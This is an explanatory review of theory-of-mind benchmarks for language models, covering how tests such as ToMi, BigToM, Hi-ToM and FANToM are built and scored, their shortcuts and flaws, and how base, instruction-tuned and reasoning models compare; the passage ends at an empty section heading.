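# Theory-of-mind benchmark scores of base, instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained language models

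## What the benchmarks ask and how the three kinds of model are made

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. The term comes from a 1978 paper on chimpanzees by David Premack and Guy Woodruff, and psychologists have since used it in studying how children come to understand other people. In recent years computer scientists have given tests like those used with children to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A typical item is a short story followed by a question about what a character believes.

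A base model is trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model, such as a chat model, is a base model trained further to follow instructions, using example answers and usually also human or model preferences. A reasoning model has had additional training, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of thought before it answers.

It matters when in training a model acquires theory of mind, because tracking beliefs helps with both cooperation and deception. Someone who knows what a colleague has missed can tell the colleague or take advantage of it. He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HI-TOM*, cite earlier studies that tie reasoning about nested beliefs to cooperation, negotiation and bidding games, and they warn that models with a stronger theory of mind could, in the wrong hands, become better at manipulating people. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or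 Not To Think, That is The Question*, list deceptive manipulation and intrusions on privacy among the risks. If pretraining already produces the ability, anyone who releases a base model also releases the ability, and every model built on it can inherit it. If the ability comes mostly from later training, a developer can measure it before and after that stage and decide whether to go ahead. *HI-TOM* leaves open how one later stage, training on human feedback, affects the ability.

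### The false-belief test

Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to a box. Sally comes back. Where will she look for her ball?

The answer is the basket. To give it, a child has to set aside their own knowledge that the ball is in the box and answer from what Sally believes. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first such test in 1983, and the version with Sally and Anne comes from a 1985 study of autistic children by Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith. The question can be worded in different ways, and the wording matters for language models. "Where does Sally think the ball is?" contains an explicit cue, the word "think". "Where will Sally look?" is an implicit cue, since it mentions only an action and the reader has to infer the belief behind it.

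A correct answer to a false-belief question is weak evidence of theory of mind on its own. A model that always names the first place mentioned in the story would answer "basket" and be right every time, without any notion of what Sally believes. The true-belief control uses the same story, except that Sally watches Anne move the ball. The right answer is now the box, so a model with that habit gets it wrong. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) credit a model with a false-belief success only if it also gets the true-belief version right, because otherwise, they reason, it may have failed to register that anything changed.

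True-belief questions are just as weak on their own. When Sally's belief matches the facts, a model can answer correctly from the facts alone. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) adopts the "non-merging" criterion of the psychologists François Quesque and Yves Rossetti, which says that a valid test must keep the character's state of mind distinct from the respondent's own. Only false-belief questions meet this criterion. A test therefore needs false-belief questions to separate Sally's view from the model's, and true-belief questions to catch a model that names the old location regardless of what Sally believes.

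Beliefs can also be about other people's beliefs. The order of a statement or question is the number of mental states in it. "Sally thinks the ball is in the basket" is first order, and "Anne thinks Sally thinks the ball is in the basket" is second order. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) counts orders the same way and gives "I think you believe that she knows" as an example of third order. A question about where the ball really is has order zero because it involves no mental state, so it is a useful check on whether a model has followed the story.

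### How the main benchmarks are built

Much of the field builds on ToMi, a benchmark that Le, Boureau and Nickel of Facebook AI Research introduced in 2019 in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*. In one of its stories, Carter and Abigail are on a porch with a potato in a green suitcase. Abigail leaves, Carter moves the potato to a green envelope, and the question is where Abigail will look for it. A script generates the stories and tracks every character's beliefs. It uses these to classify each story as true belief, false belief or second-order false belief, then discards surplus stories so that the three types are equally common. The questions cover where the object is, where it was at the start, and what characters believe up to the second order, and each answer is the name of a container.

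According to He and colleagues, these stories average about nine lines, with two containers and fewer than three characters, so a model can do well by guessing randomly between the containers. Gandhi and colleagues add that ToMi often leaves unclear who could see what, so a model's "mistake" may be a reasonable reading of an ambiguous story.

ParaphrasedToMi is a reworded version of ToMi. Its makers used GPT-3 to rephrase all the templates, then filtered the results by hand (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025, *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*). The new sentences express the actions less directly, which makes the dataset considerably more complex than the original.

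Gandhi and colleagues at Stanford University built BigToM to supply the missing controls. They started from a causal template that links what a character perceives, believes, wants and does. An event then changes the world, and the character either notices or does not. GPT-4 filled in the template with one sentence per slot. In one story Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Adding "Noor sees her coworker swapping the milk" gives the true-belief version, and adding a sentence in which she does not see the swap gives the false-belief version. The two versions are otherwise identical. The benchmark has 200 filled templates with 25 conditions each, for a total of 5,000 items, and every item has two answer options.

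The three main inferences are all first order. In "forward belief", the reader knows what the character saw and infers what the character believes. In "forward action", the reader infers what the character will do, without being told what the character believes. In "backward belief", the reader infers the character's belief from an action. For example, Mei, a pearl diver, spots a promising oyster. An octopus opens it, and there is no pearl inside. Mei then dives down to collect it, and the reader should infer that she still believes it contains a pearl. Other conditions replace the important event with an irrelevant one, such as a musician starting to play, or add a sentence that states the character's initial belief.

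People also find the backward belief items hard. Twenty online participants, tested with the initial belief stated, scored 82% on them when the character's belief was true and 72% when it was false. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the difficulty to real uncertainty about what the character had found out. That seems right (Mei might have seen the octopus and gone down to check), so 100% is not a sensible target on those items.

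The quality of the items is less settled. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that about 3% contain common-sense errors. Kim and colleagues (2025) found incoherent stories and wrong answers. They had 510 online participants answer 600 randomly chosen scenarios and kept only the 249 with more than 90% agreement. That threshold also removes items that are merely difficult, so the two findings conflict less than they first appear to. Still, scores on the 249 scenarios are not directly comparable with scores on the original set.

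Sally-Anne stories don't give the characters' reasons for what they do. *OpenToM* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives its characters preferences, personalities and motives. Each story has a "mover" and an "observer". In one, Sam, the observer, loves rubber ducks, but Amy, the mover, thinks he hates them. To be considerate, she puts a duck out of his way in her own backpack, not knowing that Sam sees her do it. GPT-3.5 wrote 596 of the stories and GPT-4 wrote 100 longer ones, using plots produced by the team's procedure, and human annotators revised them.

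Each OpenToM story comes with 23 first- and second-order questions, each answered by choosing among two or three labels. The location questions cover whether Sam thinks the duck is still where it started and exactly where he thinks it is. "Multi-hop" questions require further reasoning, such as working out whether the duck has become more or less accessible to Sam. It has become less accessible, but to work that out a reader must know both that Sam saw the move and that people do not take things from other people's backpacks. The attitude questions concern feelings, in this case how Sam feels about Amy's action. Amy's good intentions may mislead the reader, because Sam cannot see her motive, only that she has taken his favourite toy.

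The human scores for OpenToM come from three annotators who each answered five questions on 100 stories. The F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, range from 0.99 on location questions to 0.77 on second-order multi-hop questions, with 0.86 on attitude questions. Xu and colleagues computed them from the agreement between annotators, so the scores measure how clear the questions are and are only a loose target for models.

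FANToM tests models on conversations instead of narrated stories. Kim and colleagues point out that a story is someone's summary, and that a sentence such as "Carlos did not see this" gives away part of the answer. OpenToM's stories deliberately include such sentences to avoid ambiguity. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote FANToM's 256 conversations, in which several people make small talk, leaving and rejoining as they go. In one, Kailey goes to get a coffee, the others discuss Linda's new golden retriever, and Kailey comes back. The model is then asked what breed Kailey would think Linda's dog is. Although the model has read the whole conversation, it should answer that Kailey doesn't know.

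For each such piece of information, FANToM has six types of question. Two are about the belief itself, one with a free-text answer and one with two options. Two call for a list, either of everyone who could answer the factual question or of everyone who knows a fact that the question supplies. The last two are yes-or-no questions about whether each person could answer the factual question or knows the supplied fact. The repetition is deliberate. All six types depend on who was present when the information came up, so a model that answers some correctly and misses others has probably not worked out who was present. FANToM has about 10,000 questions in total, and the belief questions go up to second-order beliefs.

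As a human baseline, graduate students in computer science answered 32 sets of questions and got every question right in 87.5% of the sets. This percentage is called the all-correct score below. The students' task was somewhat easier than the models' because they did not answer the free-text or yes-or-no questions.

Later comparisons include three newer benchmarks, which Gong and colleagues describe briefly. ToMBench, from 2024, has multiple-choice questions about beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge and non-literal language, all at the first order. It was written in two languages, partly to lower the risk that models had already seen the items in training.

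ToMATO (2025) consists of conversations between language models playing characters, each with information the other lacks. Its multiple-choice questions cover beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions and knowledge at the first and second order.

ExploreToM is both a method for generating stories and a fixed test. It uses the A* algorithm to search possible plots for varied ones that models get wrong.

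### A worked example from Hi-ToM

He and colleagues, at the University of Michigan and Westlake University, built Hi-ToM in 2023 to test theory of mind beyond the second order. A script generates the stories, as in ToMi, but they are about three times as long, always have five characters, and run for one to three chapters. In each chapter, characters take turns moving an object. Every story has five questions, from order zero to order four. In half of the stories, some characters also talk to each other afterwards, publicly or privately, and may lie. Each question has 15 answer options, so the chance rate is about 6.7%, as *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) notes. He and colleagues report no human score.

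Gong and colleagues reprint one of the stories without messages. Sophia, Jacob, Lily, Lucas and Alexander enter a bathroom, where a green pepper is in a blue suitcase. They take turns in that order, and each leaves the room before the next turn begins. Sophia moves the pepper to a blue bottle, Jacob does nothing, Lily moves it to a green pantry, Lucas does nothing, and Alexander moves it back to the blue suitcase and leaves. All five then meet in a waiting room.

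| Character, in order of leaving | Where the pepper was when the character left |
|---|---|
| Sophia | blue bottle |
| Jacob | blue bottle |
| Lily | green pantry |
| Lucas | green pantry |
| Alexander | blue suitcase |

Each Hi-ToM story comes with a list of assumptions. The important one here is that a character sees everything that happens in a room until leaving it. With this assumption, a reader can answer the first-order questions directly from the table. For example, Lily thinks the pepper is in the green pantry, because it was there when she left and nobody has told her anything since.

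An example of a second-order question is "Where does Alexander think Lily thinks the pepper is?" The answer is the green pantry, because Alexander was still in the room when Lily left. He saw what she saw, and he knows that she missed what came after.

If the names are swapped, the question becomes where Lily thinks Alexander thinks the pepper is. The answer is again the green pantry. Alexander correctly believes that the pepper is in the blue suitcase, but Lily does not know that he moved it. She last saw it in the pantry, with Alexander standing there looking at it, so she assumes he thinks it is still there. Both questions have the same answer because Lily left before Alexander did.

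The same holds at any depth. Suppose the answer for some chain of names is the pepper's location when the first of them to leave did so, and another character, X, is added to the front of the chain. If X left after that first person, X saw the person leave, knows where the pepper was then, and reaches the same answer. If X left before everyone in the chain, X doesn't know about any later move and assumes they all believe the pepper is where X last saw it. Either way, the answer is the pepper's location when the first of all the named characters left. In symbols, if t(A) is the moment when A leaves and L(t) is the pepper's location at moment t, the answer for characters A₁ to Aₙ is L(min(t(A₁), …, t(Aₙ))).

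The second case requires the assumption that people expect an object to stay where they last saw it, which the benchmark does not list. A real person in Lily's position might well suspect that Lucas or Alexander would move the pepper after she left.

Under this rule, "blue bottle" is the right answer to every possible fourth-order question about this story, because each one names four of the five characters and so must include Sophia or Jacob, who both left while the pepper was in the blue bottle. It is also right for nine of the ten possible groups of three names, seven of the ten pairs, and only two of the five single names. A person may struggle to follow "Alexander thinks Lucas thinks Lily thinks Jacob thinks", but anyone who has found the rule can answer the question as easily as a first-order one. Even a crude preference for early locations is right more often as the order goes up.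 The choice among 15 options is also easier than it looks, since the story mentions only three of the containers. A model can therefore do well on this part of Hi-ToM without following each character's view of the others.

Messages are an exception to the rule, because the benchmark assumes that a character tends to trust a speaker who left the room later and so may have seen more. In another story, which He and colleagues print as a sample, William leaves while a carrot is in a red basket. Charlotte leaves after him and then claims in public that it is in a green envelope. William should believe her, although he last saw the carrot in the basket, but Hannah should not, because she left after Charlotte. Hannah then tells Charlotte in private that the carrot is in a blue container. Charlotte should believe her, while William, who cannot hear this, should still think the carrot is in the envelope.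 To answer nested questions about such a story, a reader has to track who left when, who heard what, and who knows that the others heard it.

### From base model to reasoning model

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training adjusts the model to lower its loss, the sum of −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it). The loss measures only how well the model predicts text, so training favors tracking characters' beliefs only in so far as this improves prediction. Suppose Sally's ball is moved from a basket to a box while she is away, and the story continues "she came back and looked for her ball in the basket". A model that expected "basket" has a lower loss than one that expected "box". The result of pretraining is a base model. Given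 a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, because its training text includes documents such as exam papers, where one question follows another.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a base model to answer prompts. People or other models write good replies to a large set of prompts, and training continues on these replies with the same loss as in pretraining, usually computed only on the words of the reply. The model learns to imitate the examples. If they contain no questions about nested beliefs, SFT teaches the model nothing directly about such beliefs, though it may well make an existing ability easier to see.

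The next stage is training on preferences. Human or model raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers commonly use these choices in two ways, and many use only one of them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs, to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It does this by lowering −log σ(β[d(preferred) − d(rejected)]). Here d(y) is the log of the ratio of the new model's probability of giving answer y to the model's probability of giving it before this stage. The logistic function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from where it began.

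Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, first trains a separate reward model that gives each answer a score r, such that the probability of a rater preferring answer a to answer b is σ(r(a) − r(b)). The language model then generates answers, and training pushes it towards those with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model. Both DPO and RLHF reward the answers raters prefer. Raters' preferences are usually related to correctness, but a rater who has not worked out a fourth-order question may well prefer a wrong answer with a clear explanation to a right answer without one. A model that has been through SFT, with or without preference training, is an instruction-tuned model.

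Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is usually the last stage of training. The model writes a chain of thought and a final answer, and a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution of an equation or by running the code. In the simplest form, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The intermediate steps get no separate reward. Over many rounds, the kinds of thinking that tend to lead to correct answers become more common, and the chains of thought often grow long.

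Reasoning training works best where answers are easy to check. Kim and colleagues (2025) contrast mathematics and programming, where this is true, with social reasoning, where objective answers are hard to come by. Benchmarks like ToMi and Hi-ToM are an exception because the script that generates each story also computes the answer, so a developer can train a model on them as on arithmetic. The reward is then the same for a model that follows every character's point of view and for one that has learned the first-to-leave rule.

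The names of the three kinds do not always match these stages. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without SFT. The R1-Distill models, some of which Gong and colleagues test, write long chains of thought because DeepSeek fine-tuned them on the output of its larger model R1, without any reinforcement learning of their own. Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a thinking mode that the user can switch on and off. Gong and colleagues count the two modes as a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model, but both run on the same weights. Comparing them therefore shows how writing out its thoughts changes a model's score, but not what the reasoning training added.

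## How scores are computed and what makes a comparison unfair

Researchers usually test base models and chat models on theory of mind in different ways, even when the stories are identical. They give a base model an unfinished passage and compare the probabilities it assigns to two endings, but they ask a chat or reasoning model a question and grade its written answer. This difference in method can by itself produce some of the gap between their scores.

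### Comparing probabilities

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, score models by probability on 192 short passages. In one, David stores wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes home, and the passage breaks off at "David thinks the wine is in the". The researchers read off the probabilities that the model gives to the two locations as the next word, and compute

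log-odds = log₂( p(start location) / p(end location) )

Suppose a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.30 and "fridge" 0.15. The ratio is 2, so the log-odds are 1. A positive value means the model favours the garage, which is correct because David missed the move. In the true-belief version, David knows about the move, and an answer counts as correct if the log-odds are zero or negative. If the model gives "garage" 0.10 and "fridge" 0.40, the log-odds are −2, which is also correct. Accuracy is the share of passages the model answers correctly.

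The log-odds depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001 also give log-odds of 1, although such a model puts 99.7% on other words and would almost certainly write one of those. Probability scoring can therefore detect a faint preference that would almost never show in a written answer.

It can also hide a real sensitivity to beliefs. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, point out that a model may expect a fork to be in the kitchen rather than the bedroom because forks usually are. It may similarly expect wine to be in the fridge. A model might have log-odds of −0.5 when David missed the move and −2.5 when he saw it. The log-odds differ by 2 in the right direction, but the model would still get every false-belief passage wrong and every true-belief passage right, just like a model that always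 says "fridge". Subtracting one value from the other cancels the bias towards the fridge, but accuracy alone does not.

In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) tried a different correction on GPT-3. They divided each answer's probability by how likely that answer was in general, but this made very little difference to their results.

### Grading a written answer

Researchers can grade a model's written answers only if it answers the question. In *Think Twice*, Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested a two-step prompt that first asks which events a character knows about, then asks the question using only those events. When they tried base versions of Meta's Llama 2, the models continued writing the question instead of listing the events. A few worked examples in the prompt might have helped, but the team wanted to measure what models do without examples, so they left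 out the base models and tested only the chat versions.

Commercial chat models may not allow scoring by probability. Sap and colleagues could not get the probability of a given answer through the interfaces to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so they asked the models to pick a letter. Probability scoring is also a problem for reasoning models, because probabilities measured straight after the question come before the model has done any reasoning.

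Free-text answers are harder to grade than multiple-choice letters. For FANToM, Kim and colleagues (2023) convert a model's answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They do the same with two reference answers, one from the character's point of view and one from that of someone who heard everything. The model's answer passes if it is closer to the character's. Nonsense, such as a string of repeated names, can pass this test by accident, so they also measure how many words the answer shares with the reference.

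Chat models can also decline to answer. Wilf and colleagues note that the Llama models often did, which can push a score below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. When asked to reason step by step on ToMi, the 13-billion-parameter Llama chat model scored 16.5% on false-belief questions and 63.5% on true-belief ones, an average of 40%. A model that always named the object's real location would score 0% and 100%, and one that guessed would score about 50% on both, so either would average about 50%. The ten-point shortfall suggests that some answers named neither container. Probability scoring avoids this problem because the model cannot refuse.

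Sap and colleagues show how much the scoring method can matter. In an appendix added in 2023, they tested OpenAI models on 400 questions from SocialIQa, a test about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, with three options per question. When scored by probability, a model fine-tuned on example answers got 53% and a similar model trained on human feedback got 55%. When the models had to pick a letter, the fine-tuned model did no better than chance (33%), while the one trained on human feedback reached 60%. Training on human feedback seems to add 2 points or about 27, depending on the method. With 400 questions, the standard error of each score is about 2.5 points, so the smaller gain may be noise. Most of the larger gain probably reflects a better grasp of the multiple-choice format, since there is almost no gain when the same questions are scored by probability.

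The obvious remedy is to score every model the same way. Rivière and colleagues do this with Olmo 2, a family of open models, using log-odds at each stage from pretraining to the final instruction-tuned version. But this method may underestimate a chat model, because it tests the model on finishing someone else's sentence when the model has learned to reply to a user.

### Chance levels and all-correct scores

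A score of 60% is unimpressive when there are two possible locations, because guessing gives 50%. On Hi-ToM, with its 15 options, guessing gives about 7%. One way to put the two on a common scale is to ask how far a model has come from chance to a perfect score:

(score − chance) / (100% − chance)

A score of 60% is 20% of the way from chance to perfect with two options and 57% of the way with 15. The 57% is too high for the pepper story, which mentions only three of the containers. Guessing among those three would give 33%, and a score of 60% would be 40% of the way from there to perfect.

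Requiring every answer in a set to be correct has a larger effect on scores. If a model answers each of five questions correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. FANToM asks its yes-no questions about every character in the conversation, so a set has about 12 questions even without the free-text ones.

| Accuracy on each question | All 5 correct | All 12 correct |
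|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 7% |
| 90% | 59% | 28% |
| 95% | 77% | 54% |
| 98% | 90% | 78% |

A modest improvement in per-question accuracy can therefore raise the 12-question score a lot. Going from 80% to 95% per question raises the 12-question score from 7% to 54%, and a reader who saw only the 12-question scores might conclude that a new ability had appeared.

Errors are seldom independent, however. With five questions at 90% each, the all-correct score can be as high as 90%, if all the mistakes fall in the same sets, or as low as 50%, if no set contains more than one. On FANToM, a model that works out who was present should tend to get whole sets right or wrong, while one that reacts to the wording of each question should scatter its mistakes. (Some conversations are also harder than others, which would bunch the mistakes together for a duller reason.)

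Hi-ToM reports a similar measure, "joint accuracy", which counts an answer as correct only if the model also answered every lower-order question about the same story correctly. This exaggerates how much harder the higher orders are. A model with 90% accuracy at every order and independent errors would have a joint accuracy of 90% at order zero and 59% at order four. This effect alone is far too small to explain the results for the models He and colleagues tested, whose joint accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero and whose ordinary accuracy also fell.

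### Differences between the models

Two models can differ in more than their last stage of training. Rivière and colleagues compared Olmo 2 with Pythia, an older family of base models of similar sizes trained on roughly a tenth as much text. The Pythia models scored at chance at every size, while the larger Olmo 2 models rose above chance during pretraining. Anyone who compared a base Pythia with an instruction-tuned Olmo 2 would credit the tuning with some of the improvement that came from the extra text.

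Prompts may differ too. Kim and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models extra instructions on how to format their answers, and report that scores were significantly lower without them. The gap between two models then depends partly on how much formatting instruction each one got, though such instructions seem reasonable because they can keep a correct answer from being marked wrong for its format. In an all-correct score, a single badly formatted answer fails the whole set.

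The choice of baseline matters at least as much. On ParaphrasedToMi, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o scored 59.5% when it answered directly and 67.0% when prompted for a chain of thought. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, at its medium setting, scored 70.8%, about 11 points above GPT-4o's direct answers and about 4 above its chain-of-thought answers. The larger gap includes the effect of writing out reasoning as well as the effect of reasoning training, so the chain-of-thought baseline is a better guide to what the training added.

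A chain of thought does not always raise the baseline score. In tests by Wilf and colleagues, it raised GPT-4's score on ToMi's false-belief questions from 25.5% to 74.25%, but lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 67.25% to 34%. GPT-4's true-belief score, however, dropped from 90.75% to 61.75%. Its score over all ToMi questions rose by only 8 points, so a paper that reported only the false-belief score would show a gain six times as large.

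Output limits mostly lower the scores of reasoning models. A model that reaches the limit before finishing its chain of thought never gives an answer, and the grader marks it wrong. At least one study set the limit at 2,048 tokens, which a long chain of thought can easily exceed.

Test items in the training data are harder to detect. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 report, which Sap and colleagues cite, that the model's training data included some test data from BIG-Bench, a large collection that includes SocialIQa questions. A related concern is that GPT-4 helped write BigToM. Without a chain of thought, GPT-4 scored 89% on BigToM's false-belief questions and 25.5% on ToMi's. Wilf and colleagues suspect that it did well on BigToM partly because it had helped write the benchmark. It probably also helped that BigToM's stories state outright whether the character noticed the change.

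Hu and colleagues describe a version of the problem that they call "training away", in which a company may update a closed model on the examples critics used to expose its failures. They compare this to a multiplication program that looks up answers in a table and adds an entry each time it gets one wrong. Its score keeps rising, but it never learns to multiply. They recommend testing open models, which stay fixed once released. Comparing stages of a single open model also helps, because any test items in the pretraining data are there for every stage. Models from different companies may have been trained on different test items, and comparisons between them probably favour reasoning models, which tend to be newer, so more published tests could have entered their training data.

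Finally, a test can be too easy to separate the models or measure how much reasoning training helps. On the filtered version of BigToM that Kim and colleagues (2025) used, GPT-4o scored 98.0% without a chain of thought. The best result for o1 was 99.2%, a difference of three questions out of 249.

### Faulty items and shortcuts

Some answer keys are wrong. When Sap and colleagues ran the code that generates ToMi, they found false-belief questions whose official answer was the object's real location, as if the character had seen everything. Removing these cut one set of stories by about 14%, from 5,994 to 5,170. A model loses points on such questions if it tracks beliefs correctly and gains points if it ignores them, so results on the original and corrected versions are not comparable.

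Before FANToM was released, crowdworkers checked the answers to its two-option belief questions, and the roughly 8.6% of question sets they marked as wrong were dropped.

Kim and colleagues (2025) re-annotated 600 BigToM scenarios two years after the benchmark was published and kept only 249. They describe the 600 as a random sample in the main text, but report in the appendix that they took the first 100 from each of six question types. Each item received 13 ratings on average, so two dissenting votes typically put it below the 90% threshold.

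Agreement varied widely by question type. It averaged 94% when people inferred a false belief from what a character saw, 69% when they predicted what a character with a false belief would do, and 68%, the lowest, when they inferred a true belief from an action. The uniform 90% cut-off presumably removed far more of some types than of others, so the 249 remaining questions are cleaner but also a different mix. It probably removed many of the questions about what a character will do, which are the closest to "Where will Sally look?"

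An item with a correct answer key can still be a poor test if a simple rule is enough to find the answer. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, audited eight datasets for such shortcuts. They showed a language model a small sample of questions with answers and asked it to propose simple rules, such as "choose the last container mentioned". They then turned each rule into a few lines of code and ran it on other questions from the same dataset. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They separately checked for statistical links between the correct answer and surface features such as its length.

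In their audit, Zhong and colleagues flagged ExploreToM, FANToM, ToMi and Hi-ToM, and on each the shortcuts scored more than 10 points higher than GPT-4o. They did not flag OpenToM, ToMATO or two datasets that combine text with video, but they acknowledge that they may have missed some shortcuts. BigToM was not among the eight datasets audited.

Some of the four findings are more damaging than others. The ExploreToM finding is serious because naming the only or most prominent room in the story, or else the last container mentioned, gives the right answer 87% of the time. For ToMi, the two rules that Zhong and colleagues describe are to name the final container if the question contains "really" or "now", and the first container if it asks about the beginning. Those questions are controls that test facts, and the rules are simply the correct way to answer them. The rules inflate a model's overall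 ToMi score, but they do not show that a model can answer the belief questions without tracking beliefs.

In FANToM, a model can correctly answer 85% of the yes-no questions about who knows something by saying "yes" whenever the character's name appears in the conversation. This is a serious weakness if those questions are scored alone. The all-correct score, which requires every answer in a set to be right, is somewhat less vulnerable because the rule probably fails for the character who stepped out.

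The rule for Hi-ToM is to give the object's location when the outermost character left. Zhong and colleagues report that this rule is right 95% of the time overall and 99% at the third and fourth orders. Taken literally, it fails on the pepper story. The outermost character in "Alexander thinks Lily thinks" is Alexander, who left when the pepper was in the blue suitcase, but the answer is the green pantry. Zhong and colleagues may have meant something closer to the first-to-leave rule. That rule can also fail on stories with messages, so the 95% is surprisingly high if the audit included them.

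Zhong and colleagues consider these datasets acceptable for testing and harmful mainly for training, where a model has thousands of chances to discover the rule. That seems too lenient for Hi-ToM, because a reasoning model that writes out when each character left could discover the first-to-leave rule during the test.

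## Comparisons of released base and instruction-tuned models

The belief that instruction tuning and human feedback improve theory of mind became common in 2023, when several teams tested OpenAI's models in order of release and found that the newest usually did best. The newer models had been tuned more elaborately, but most also had a different base model.

The oldest model, davinci, is a base model and the largest version of GPT-3. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to make text-davinci-001. It made text-davinci-002, released in January 2022, by similarly tuning a newer base model, later known as GPT-3.5. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, the examples for text-davinci-002 included human-written answers and model-written answers that had been scored highly, while text-davinci-003, from November 2022, was trained with RLHF. GPT-3.5 Turbo and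 GPT-4 followed in March 2023, both also trained with human feedback. Only the comparison between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 comes close to isolating one stage of training, and OpenAI may have changed other things between them.

### Opposite conclusions about GPT-3

In 2022, Sap and colleagues first tested base models. They put up to 24 solved ToMi questions in the prompt before the one GPT-3 had to answer, and counted whichever location got the higher probability as its answer. With these examples, davinci got 90–100% of the factual questions right but at best 60% of the questions about beliefs, where guessing gives 50%. Smaller versions of GPT-3 did not exceed 55%. The team suspected that the training text was to blame, because articles and books address a general reader, don't show whether that reader understood, and mostly describe the thoughts of one main character. They suggested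 that models might learn more from dialogue and interaction.

A few months later, Kosinski (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. Research assistants at Stanford wrote 40 new tasks, half of them Sally-Anne stories and half stories about a container with a misleading label. In one container story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside it. The model had to complete sentences such as "She believes that the bag is full of". A model solved a task only if it completed three sentences correctly for the story and three more for a reversed version.

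Under this rule text-davinci-001 solved about 30% of the tasks, text-davinci-002 solved 70%, and text-davinci-003 solved 93%, which Kosinski compared to the performance of nine-year-olds. The paper suggests that theory of mind emerged as a by-product of better language skills. The rest of the series counts against instruction tuning as the cause, although the two best models had both gone through it. The tuned text-davinci-001 did no better than BLOOM, an open base model of about the same size. The largest jump, from 30% to 70%, came when OpenAI switched to a newer base model and kept a similar kind of tuning.

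In March 2023 Sap and colleagues tested the newer OpenAI models on 400 ToMi questions and 400 SocialIQa questions, with no solved examples in the prompt. On ToMi, davinci scored at chance, text-davinci-002 scored 17 points higher than davinci, and text-davinci-003 scored 19 points higher. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 improved little on those scores. The gains over davinci were on the factual questions, while on questions about beliefs GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 60% and GPT-4 scored 59%.

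The tuned models probably gained a little on belief questions too. Factual questions make up 28% of the full set from which the 400 questions were drawn. If the sample had the same mix, going from chance to perfect accuracy on factual questions would add 14 points to a model's overall score, so at least 3 of the 17 points must have come from other questions.

GPT-4 probably did not score 59% by guessing. In the later tests by Wilf and colleagues, it mostly named the object's real location when it answered false-belief questions directly, and it got far more of them right with a chain of thought. The March 2023 figure therefore reflects GPT-4's direct answers, not the best it could do.

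### Stricter scoring

Model scores in Kosinski's study fell after reviewers asked for changes. The revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, adds three true-belief controls to every task. In the controls for the popcorn story, Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell her what the bag contains. The false-belief story and its three controls each have a reversed version, and each version has two sentences to complete, one about the facts and one about the belief. A model must complete all 16 sentences correctly to solve a task.

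Under the new rule, text-davinci-002 solved 5% of the tasks, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo each solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, which is about the level of six-year-olds. GPT-4 did better on misleading labels (90%) than on Sally-Anne stories (60%). The journal version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), gives the same overall figures for the last three models.

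The score of text-davinci-003 had dropped from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories, and to 20% with the controls. A model that always assumed characters are wrong would fail every control and score zero, so the 20% is evidence that text-davinci-003 had not succeeded earlier just by making that assumption. The longer list of completions may explain the second drop by itself. Suppose the 60% is the share of tasks in which the model got both versions of the false-belief story right. If each pair of controls is as hard as that pair and the errors are independent, the model should solve 0.6⁴, or 13%, of the full tasks, which is less than the 20% it actually solved.

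By the same arithmetic, GPT-4's lead is smaller per completion than per task. If errors are independent, 90% accuracy on each completion would solve 19% of the tasks, and 98% accuracy would solve 72%. The remaining lead is also hard to attribute to human feedback itself, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained with human feedback too.

Researchers still disagree about what the tasks measure. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, accept that the controls exclude simple heuristics but want researchers to rule out associative learning too, as animal researchers try to do. Hu and colleagues think the two sides partly mean different things by "having" theory of mind. Most positive findings show that models give the same answers as people, while most negative ones come from tests of whether models reach those answers in the same way.

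### Worked examples and cautious answers

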